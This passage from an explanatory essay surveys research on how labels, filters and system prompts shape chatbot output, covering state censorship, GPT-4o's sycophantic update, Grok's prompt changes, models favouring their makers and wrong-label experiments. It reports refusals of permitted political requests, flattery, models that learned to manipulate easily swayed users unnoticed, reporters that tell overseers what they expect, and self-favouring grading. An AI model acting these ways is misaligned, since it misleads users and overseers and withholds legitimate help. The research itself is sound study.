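Filters, as well as training labels, could have caused these results. A filter is a separate program that blocks a question before it reaches the model or deletes the reply. The four "Content Exists Risk" errors probably came from one. Qiu and colleagues and Pan and Xu both used companies' online services, so they couldn't rule out filters for other replies. Liu and colleagues counted a platform's block as a refusal.

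When people run a model on their own computers, it runs without the company's filter. Naseh and colleagues report that R1 still censors when run this way, and Casademunt and colleagues studied downloadable versions of Qwen3. Filters may add to the censorship online, but some of it must be in the models.

State-approved wording in a model's answers could come from skewed source text, without any safety label. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found Chinese state-coordinated media in an open training dataset. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on just 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80% of the time, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's, according to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, which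 no Chinese company trained, gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English 84% of the time.

Refusals are harder to explain this way, because newspaper articles don't contain an AI assistant's apologies for being unable to answer. The comparison between R1 and V3 also points to later training. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so the two share most of their source text, yet V3 censored only 13.4% of the prompts. Selection exaggerates the difference, but R1 also censored nearly all of the fresh questions, which suggests that selection doesn't explain most of it.

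If skewed Chinese text were the main cause, one would expect Chinese models to censor much less in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and other models. The table of languages above is less useful here because Naseh and colleagues chose its prompts based on R1's behaviour in English.

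Ko found the opposite on ten questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, wrote and scored the test, and suspects that DeepSeek deliberately targets English speakers, but ten questions are too few to support that. The Chinese versions also used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which may have led the model towards Taiwanese sources.

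Counting only outright refusals can also mislead comparisons across languages, because it misses evasive replies. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by recommending official channels, but only 2% in English.

The remaining alternative explanation for refusals is ordinary caution. Before building their own set of prompts, Naseh and colleagues tried an existing set of 1,156 on Chinese political subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, and many asked for something that would be harmful in any country. Total refusal rates don't separate caution from state censorship either. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used prompts based on Wikipedia articles and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, more than DeepSeek's 2.5% in English. But the subjects DeepSeek refused included freedom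 of speech in China, while those OpenAI's GPT-5 refused included political animosity.

Models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of Pan and Xu's 145 questions when asked in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and other models shrank on the 30 less sensitive questions, which general caution or weaker technology wouldn't explain. Liu and colleagues isolated the political element by changing only the place names and the word for the government. Kimi, a Chinese model, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities.

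| Models | Request set in China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

This comparison is the best evidence that the refusals are not just ordinary caution, because the requested activity is the same in every column. It is also more reliable than Liu and colleagues' broader comparison of political and non-political requests, where the apparent difference between Chinese and US models disappeared when they excluded two US models. Neither test can show that Chinese law caused the refusals.

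The US models' 22.9% has no obvious connection to a duty under Chinese law. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from Meta's independent Oversight Board, found something similar. Researchers in Australia asked ten models, nearly all American, for material criticising political leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, though Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. One refusal from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick included the explanation that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

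According to the research network DCN, Nicolas Suzor, who wrote about the test for the Board, stresses that it doesn't show why the models refuse. They may refuse because the source text associates criticism of Xi with danger, or because a safety label meant to protect users from arrest applies even to someone in Australia. In either case, a model can pick up part of a state's policy even if its maker has no legal duty to that state.

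## AI companies: user ratings, paid labellers and the maker's reputation

Chinese companies write some of their labels because the law requires it, but every company that makes a chatbot also writes labels for its own reasons. Its stated goal is usually helpfulness or truthfulness. The company earns money when people keep using the chatbot, and embarrassing output hurts its reputation. It also decides who rates the chatbot's answers, what instructions the raters get and how much each rating counts.

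### From a pair of answers to a score

Companies usually train a model on a large body of text and on example replies, then put it through *reinforcement learning*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the training program scores them using one or more reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

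People can't score every reply by hand, so a *reward model* does much of the scoring. It learns from *preference data*, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

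Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 75 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(75 ÷ 25), or about 1.1. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 points to every score would not change the probabilities.

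The formula ignores why a rater preferred an answer. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one compliments the user and 60% of raters pick it. The reward model learns a bonus of ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.4, for the compliment. The size of the bonus depends on how consistently raters agree, not on how much the difference matters. If 95% of raters slightly prefer tidy formatting, it gets a bonus of about 2.9. If only 60% of raters notice a dangerous error and the others happen to prefer the answer that contains it, avoiding the error gets a bonus of about 0.4.

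Companies often combine several signals, for instance in a weighted sum. In a made-up example, a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. Answer A points out that the business plan's figures don't add up, and answer B calls the plan inspired. A reward model trained on careful raters' choices gives A 3 points and B 2. A second signal, predicting whether users will click "thumbs up", gives A 1 point and B 4. The two weights add up to 1.

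| Weight on user feedback | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | under 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 95% |

The winner changes once user feedback has more than a quarter of the weight, although the careful raters' opinion is the same in every row. The threshold is a quarter because the gap in user feedback is three times as wide as the gap in the careful raters' scores.

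The last column shows how training magnifies small leads. Companies commonly subtract from the score a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of B over A by e^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ β), where R is the combined score. The column is for a model that can give only these two answers, starts out equally likely to give either, and is trained with a β of 0.2. B's lead of 0.6 points multiplies its odds by about 20.

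### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update combined several changes, including to how the model used memory and how fresh its data was. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's account includes no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs data,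 so it is unknown how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

The explanation is plausible, though, because a user can click thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, long before finding out whether the advice was good. Someone who invests in the restaurant may approve of the answer in April and lose the money in December, and the training data will contain only the approval. Users who don't click leave no label.

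Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Results from the company's standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other people's. Those users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

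OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The update had also been trained on thumbs data, so a good result was expected and only weak evidence that the model had become more helpful. A developer who tests an arrest-prediction model on more arrest records has the same problem. The testers' unease was more informative because they did not judge the model by whether users would click a button.

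A company has a commercial stake in what such tests measure, since people who enjoy using an assistant are more likely to come back and to pay for it. OpenAI let favourable user reactions outweigh its testers' doubts, though nothing in its account suggests that anyone wanted a flatterer, and its published guidelines discourage sycophancy. Other companies watch similar numbers. At xAI, Elon Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the company's chatbot, Grok, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

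Once the flattery became obvious, OpenAI had a reputational reason to curb it. It withdrew the update within days and promised to block future releases over problems such as deception "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

A/B tests could miss less obvious effects of user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real users may react differently, but a problem confined to 2% of users would barely change the average result of an A/B test.

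### xAI's instructions to its tutors

ChatGPT's users click thumbs up or down by whatever standard they like, but paid labellers follow a manual. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell explains that developers write down the stances they prefer, and human reviewers or AI systems then grade the chatbot's replies against those stances.

xAI told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to Snoswell's summary of a Business Insider investigation. The training documents also said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which also cites Business Insider, adds that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive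 topics.

Musk argues that other companies' chatbots have a left-wing bias that stops them from telling the truth. Some evidence supports him. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites several studies that place most leading models left of centre. A company that wants a neutral model could reasonably ask its labellers to watch for this bias. xAI also has a commercial reason to do so, because it sells Grok as the alternative. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) covered the company's promotion of Grok 4.20 in those terms in March 2026.

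An instruction that names only one side's faults gives the training no stopping point. Suppose tutors compare a left-slanted answer with an equally right-slanted one, and the manual leads 70% of them to pick the second. The reward model then learns to score the right-slanted answer higher by ln(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85. That gap is the same whether Grok leans left, right or neither way, so training keeps rewarding moves to the right after the model has reached the centre. An instruction to mark down slant in either direction would not have this effect.

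It is hard to say how strongly the real instructions affected Grok, because the published accounts don't give the number of ratings that followed them or the weight those ratings had in training. Outsiders don't have the ratings, so they can only infer what the tutors rewarded from Grok's answers, which also depend on its system prompt.

### Labels or prompts?

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Labels change the model itself through training, whereas a company can change the chatbot's answers the same day by rewriting the system prompt.

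Several of Grok's best-known failures followed changes to its prompt, so they are not evidence about the tutors' labels. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes three of them. In February 2025, users found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without Musk's involvement and that the company had removed it. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts. In July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok soon praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users.

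The New York Times measured the effect of the prompts more systematically by putting 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

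Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also found that Grok had moved to the right on an online political quiz, but gives fine-tuning as the most likely cause. In its example, Grok was asked about the biggest threat to Western civilisation and named misinformation. Musk complained and promised to fix this in the morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates. A new prompt would explain such a quick change at least as well as new training, and the Times's test shows that prompts can shift many answers.

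The tutors could have influenced Grok even though it gives neutral answers without the prompts. If its source text had made it lean well to the left, their labels could have moved it back to the middle. xAI could find out by training two versions that differ only in those labels.

In tests from 2026, Grok was to the right of its competitors, but not always right of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play scenarios from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between +19 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much between scenarios that this average is not significantly different from zero.

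In a Washington Post test in June, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any of the other five models. But 40% of its answers still contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. On transgender rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone deliberately intervened on that topic. That may be right, but we can't tell from the match alone whether the cause was a label, a prompt or the posts on Musk's social network X that Grok trains on.

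Evidence from Sweden suggests a broader tendency. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' positions on 107 propositions from the country's 2026 election. Grok's answers had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models. On a scale where positive numbers mean support, it scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83. It also supported imprisoning children more strongly, scoring +1.40 against the others' average of +0.63. xAI probably didn't write instructions about Swedish law, so a list of corrected answers is an unlikely explanation. A general preference learned from ratings could produce this pattern, but so could a general instruction in Grok's prompt.

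### Opinions and checkable facts

A chatbot's political answers can change without making it less accurate on factual questions. *@Grok Is This True?* studied 1.67 million fact-checking requests made on X to Grok or a competitor, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's public replies agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, compared with 64% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. Versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface (API) did better, with no significant difference from the fact-checkers.

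*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of that research, which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Both Grok and Perplexity also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than other posts, as professional fact-checkers had in earlier studies. A model that simply favoured the right would probably have rated those posts as inaccurate less often than others.

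These results suggest that xAI's changes affected Grok's opinions more than its judgement of checkable claims, but they don't rule out some damage to that judgement. The requests span the prompt changes of July 2025, and an average over eight months could hide a temporary fall in accuracy. Fact-checkers who agree only about 60% of the time are also an imprecise measure of accuracy. Wack and Warren found a higher rate of agreement between chatbots in early 2026, when Perplexity agreed with Grok on 84% of the posts Grok had called true and 80% of those it had called false. But two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

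### Going easy on the maker

AI companies have a more direct conflict of interest when they label replies to news about themselves, because their own chatbots may have to discuss their scandals. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models go easier on their makers. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. Most of the stories came from an automated search of The New York Times and of popular links on the technology forum Hacker News. The 25 prompts ranged from asking for a summary to asking whether the story justified a boycott. Other models rated the tone, content and completeness of each reply from 1 to 5, with higher scores for replies more favourable to the company.

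Raw averages would mislead because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are gentler about every company. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for the average effect of each model, story, judge and prompt, and measured how much extra favour a company's models showed to that company. For example, suppose Grok averages 3.0 on stories about xAI and 2.8 on other stories, while other companies' models average 2.2 and 2.6. Grok is 0.2 points gentler on xAI than on other companies, and the other models are 0.4 points harsher on it, so the extra favour is 0.6 points. Dividing by 4, the width of the scale, gives 0.15.

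| Company | Extra favour towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they differ in size. OpenAI's figure is about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale, too small to notice in a single conversation. The models that acted as judges did not favour their own makers. Allowing for whether a story appeared after a model's training data ended hardly changed the estimates.

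DeepSeek's figure could partly reflect the Chinese content rules, since a story that embarrasses DeepSeek may also embarrass China. But Alibaba works under the same rules, and its models showed no such favour. The estimates for these two companies are also based on relatively few stories.

Anthropic's Claude models questioned whether a story was genuine in about 22% of their replies about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies, according to a keyword search. Two of them sometimes said that Anthropic made them and told the user to discount their answer for that reason, which no other model did. At each of the four companies whose models showed favour, the newest and most capable model showed the least or tied for the least. This may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

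Finke and Casper's experiment does not show where the favour comes from. A company could have trained it in deliberately, perhaps covertly. It could also be a side effect of, for instance, training on employees' writing, which may be favourable to the company. Or a model could have developed the tendency in some other way.

Finke and Casper find a hint of the first explanation in the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which tells Claude to be cautious about reputational, legal, political and financial harm to Anthropic. The passage concerns harm caused by Claude's own actions, and an honest summary of a critical article hardly qualifies. A labeller or a grading model could still apply it too broadly and prefer replies that defend the company. Someone would need to examine the ratings to establish that this happened.

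### When the company should make no difference

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions whose answers should not depend on which company the user mentions. In one, the user is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

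Some replies treated this as a question about the named company's prospects, which would make the company relevant. In a second test, the company had no bearing on the question. The user quoted a tweet that tagged one company and argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. The user then asked how likely any company was to get there with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more optimistic answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave less optimistic ones when it tagged Google.

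In a third test, a user with an interesting job had an offer of better-paid but duller work at another AI company, and asked only for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a study of how employees can reshape dull jobs more often when the offer came from Anthropic (50% of replies) than when the user would be leaving Anthropic (15%). It also described the study in terms more favourable to accepting the offer when Anthropic had made it. Every sentence in such a reply could be true, so a labeller who checked one reply for accuracy would find nothing wrong. To see the bias, someone would have to compare many replies to both versions of the question.

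OpenAI's models did somewhat favour their own company in a grading task. Researchers took four answers written by the same model, randomly labelled them with the names of different models, and asked an AI agent to pick the best. On general questions, OpenAI's Codex picked answers labelled "gpt-4o" more often than those labelled "claude-opus-3", and Anthropic's Claude Code did the reverse. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose its own company's label 37% of the time and OpenAI's 26% of the time, while Codex treated the two equally. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias.

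The results shouldn't be read as a ranking of companies, because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude and so were more likely to end up with questions on which Claude does badly. But Finke and Casper used different questions and found similar results for Anthropic and Google. A commercial stake evidently doesn't lead every company's models to favour their maker, since Google has as much to lose from bad publicity as Anthropic does.

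### The identity a model is told it has

A model might favour its maker even if no rater did. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of positive and negative words and asked them to put one of two names beside each word. On its public website, GPT-4o nearly always matched "GPT" with the positive words and "Gemini" with the negative ones. The preference vanished when the researchers used the API. They suspected that the model couldn't identify itself without the website's system prompt, which begins by stating which model it is.

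The researchers then supplied an identity themselves. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured the first name in each pair (50% means no preference).

| Names compared | Told that it is ChatGPT | Told that it is Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai (the two companies' chief executives) | 38.0% | 9.0% |

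A single false sentence about its identity was enough to turn GPT-4o against its maker, OpenAI. Models also favoured an invented company when told it had created them, and no rater can have rewarded praise for a company that doesn't exist. Mentioning the name alone doesn't explain the result, because the statement "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT. The effect was weaker for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which preferred Google's Pichai to OpenAI's Altman whichever model it was told it was.

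The assigned identity also affected practical judgements. Models rated job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option connected with the model they had been told they were. Telling the models to be neutral made little difference.

A model's bias towards its maker is therefore weak evidence that the company's labels rewarded that bias. Training may have taught the model to speak well of itself in general, with a system prompt supplying the name. Ratings could have contributed to that habit, but so could human writing, in which people tend to present themselves favourably.

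But identity doesn't easily explain all of Finke and Casper's results. Their published prompts don't tell the model who made it. GPT-4o still favoured OpenAI slightly, by 0.032 with a confidence interval that excludes zero, even though they reached it through an API, where Lehr and colleagues had found no preference without a stated identity. The two studies used different tasks and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, so this only hints that something in its training favoured the company by name. A general habit of self-praise also doesn't explain why xAI's figure is four times OpenAI's, unless Grok is much more aware of its maker or much more inclined to praise itself.

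Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the 206-story experiment and giving each model a false identity. If Grok was told that it was Gemini, and it then excused Google's scandals and stopped excusing xAI's, the stated identity would be enough to explain its favouritism. If it kept defending xAI, its training text or ratings would be the more likely cause.

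## Experiments with labels known to be wrong

Outsiders can't tell what the tutors' ratings taught Grok, because they have no second Grok trained without those ratings. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions with known answers, supplying false labels themselves, and comparing the trained model with both the truth and the labels. Most of these experiments address the worry that people will someday have to rate the work of AI systems that know more than they do, so they simulate raters who make mistakes out of ignorance rather than self-interest. But the model is trained only on the labels, so the reason for the mistakes affects what it learns only if it changes which labels are wrong.

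### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a high-tech vault. The AI chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show after each one. Some actions would fool the camera. If the AI can predict the fake footage correctly, it must in some sense have worked out that the footage is fake. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report facts like this when its developers can't see them.

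The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on scenes that people can label with confidence. This training could produce either of two quite different reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the model has inferred about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

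In this made-up example, the question is always whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

| | What happens | What the camera shows | Rater's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| 3 | A thief takes it and tapes a photo over the lens | A hand, then a crooked photo | No | No | No |
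| 4 | A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training commonly penalises a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the recorded label. If both reporters are 99% sure of each answer, each has a total penalty of 0.03 on the first three cases, so training on those cases can't favour either one. Adding the fourth case favours the simulator. The rater wrongly labels it "yes", so the translator's correct answer of "no" raises its total to 4.64, while the simulator's total rises only to 0.04.

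Christiano and colleagues set rater errors aside for most of their report, because the problem remains without them. If the rater never errs in training, the two reporters have the same penalty, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. As in the two-district example, the labels alone aren't enough to identify the target, but here the model already has the right answer somewhere inside it.

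Developers might try to favour the translator another way. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a bonus for reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator's answers can change with events off camera. A simulator could earn the bonus by randomizing its answers. If a human viewer would be 70% sure of "yes", it could answer "yes" 70% of the time, using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers. Its answers would then vary with that state without reporting anything about it.

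### Alice's answers and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a model trained to give wrong answers still represents the correct ones internally. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". They built 12 datasets and trained eight models on each, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. The mistakes were meant to be somewhat plausible, as these five show.

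| Question | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Its longitude is above zero, so it lies to the east |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's most populous city |
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit of the result is one too high |
| Did this person write this book? | The author's first name is right |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

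The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They trained each probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested it on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name. A probe that had found how the model represents the truth should give the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one.

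They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

On average, a probe trained on Bob's labels set the floor at an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Learning to give Bob's answers had evidently not erased the right ones. DeepSeek's R1 showed the same separation, since its reasoning sometimes contained points that its answers left out.

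Probes that read the model's later layers, nearer to its output, sometimes failed by reproducing Bob's answers. When Alice's name is in the prompt, the answer the model is about to give matches the truth, so a probe trained on those prompts can learn to track either one. The probe itself can therefore be a translator or a simulator, the same two possibilities it was supposed to tell apart.

Mallen and colleagues also tried probes that need no labels. One looks for a pattern of activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This makes it much less appealing, because a method that needs no labels should benefit from unlabelled data. On the datasets about capitals and authors, the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes, which left the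 floor and ceiling so close together that the recovery figures mean little.

It is simpler to detect that something is wrong than to recover the right answer. The researchers recorded the models' normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. But they had taught every model the correct answers under Alice's name and knew which prompts to trust, whereas an auditor of police or tax records has no records already marked as reliable.

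### A strong student with a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it did with many errors. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on only those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

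Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues attribute this to what a large model has already learned in pretraining, which means the labels only need to indicate which task is wanted. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

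The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to the ratings that AI companies collect. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The test used OpenAI's preference data for ChatGPT and counted the human raters' choices as the correct answers. A higher score therefore meant closer agreement with the raters, whatever their biases were.

Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must also have copied some errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the reward task often rose at first and then fell before the student finished its first pass through the data. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, probably because a small model's errors are hard for another model to predict, at least from limited data.

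### Why the pattern of errors matters more than their number

Suppose a teacher mislabels 20 of every 100 questions. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels in any group of similar questions are right, and a student that follows the majority in each group will be right every time. If the teacher instead mislabels the 20 longest questions, every long question has a wrong label, and a student that learns this pattern scores 80%, the same as its teacher.

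Burns and colleagues tested both extremes with simple classifiers. When they flipped labels at random, students were far more accurate than their labels. When the teacher used only some of the information available to the students, they could predict the teacher's errors exactly and barely improved on it. In a further test, a sentence added to every question stated the teacher's verdict, which made copying the easiest thing to learn. Recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to under 5% with the confidence term.

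Later work has measured how often a model repeats errors in the labels it learned from. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examines a smaller model that learned to mark names of people, places and the like in text from labels written by a large language model. The larger model had also missed about 79% of the names that the smaller model missed. The overlap was 63% for text wrongly marked as a name and 55% for names put in the wrong category. Some of this overlap would occur without copying, since some passages are difficult for both models. Still, omissions were among the errors that the two models shared most often. This is a concern for models trained on enforcement records, where the most common error is probably a violation that nobody recorded.

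Errors can also come from the mix of examples in the data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most of the cows are in pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. Cows in deserts and camels in pastures are the minority group. They proved, for a simplified model, that a student given enough data always improves on its teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's and the student's data. If the shares differ, the improvement tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can disappear, however much data the student gets.

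In their theory, the labels that train the teacher contain only random noise. The problem comes from the mix of cases, so it is closer to the effect of a selection policy than to that of a biased verdict rule. An agency that moved its inspectors to new districts could cause this kind of mismatch even if its verdicts were honest. The researchers had some success retraining the student on the cases where it is most confident, which does not require knowing who belongs to which group.

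*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, a student that simply trains on a biased teacher's labels will not converge on the truth as the data grow, and that mixing in a second biased source generally doesn't help. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that learns which of the teacher's labels to keep. Students trained on the kept labels perform nearly as well as they would have with true labels, but the filter has to learn from cases with known answers.

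Ordinary testing doesn't reveal these effects. In experiments for *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models trained with up to 25% wrong labels appeared to perform well as long as the test labels contained the same errors.

### Doing without the rater

A developer could ignore bad labels and use the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. With small training sets, this worked as well as training on correct labels.

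In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual test data were too convenient. They tried several methods on a set of statements from a fact-checking website in which accuracy and political leaning were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, because it was the more prominent difference to the model. On comments from a news site, the methods tended to find toxicity when the prompt was about something else.

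The researchers also varied the balance of the training examples, in one test using computer commands of which 99% or 100% were harmless. Existing methods did significantly worse on imbalanced data. A method without labels would face a similar imbalance in enforcement data, because most people in a tax or police file have no recorded violation. Canavan and colleagues found no technique that worked reliably. A developer who discards an enforcer's labels removes the enforcer's preferences, but may replace them with whatever distinction is most prominent in the model.

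### A proof about graders

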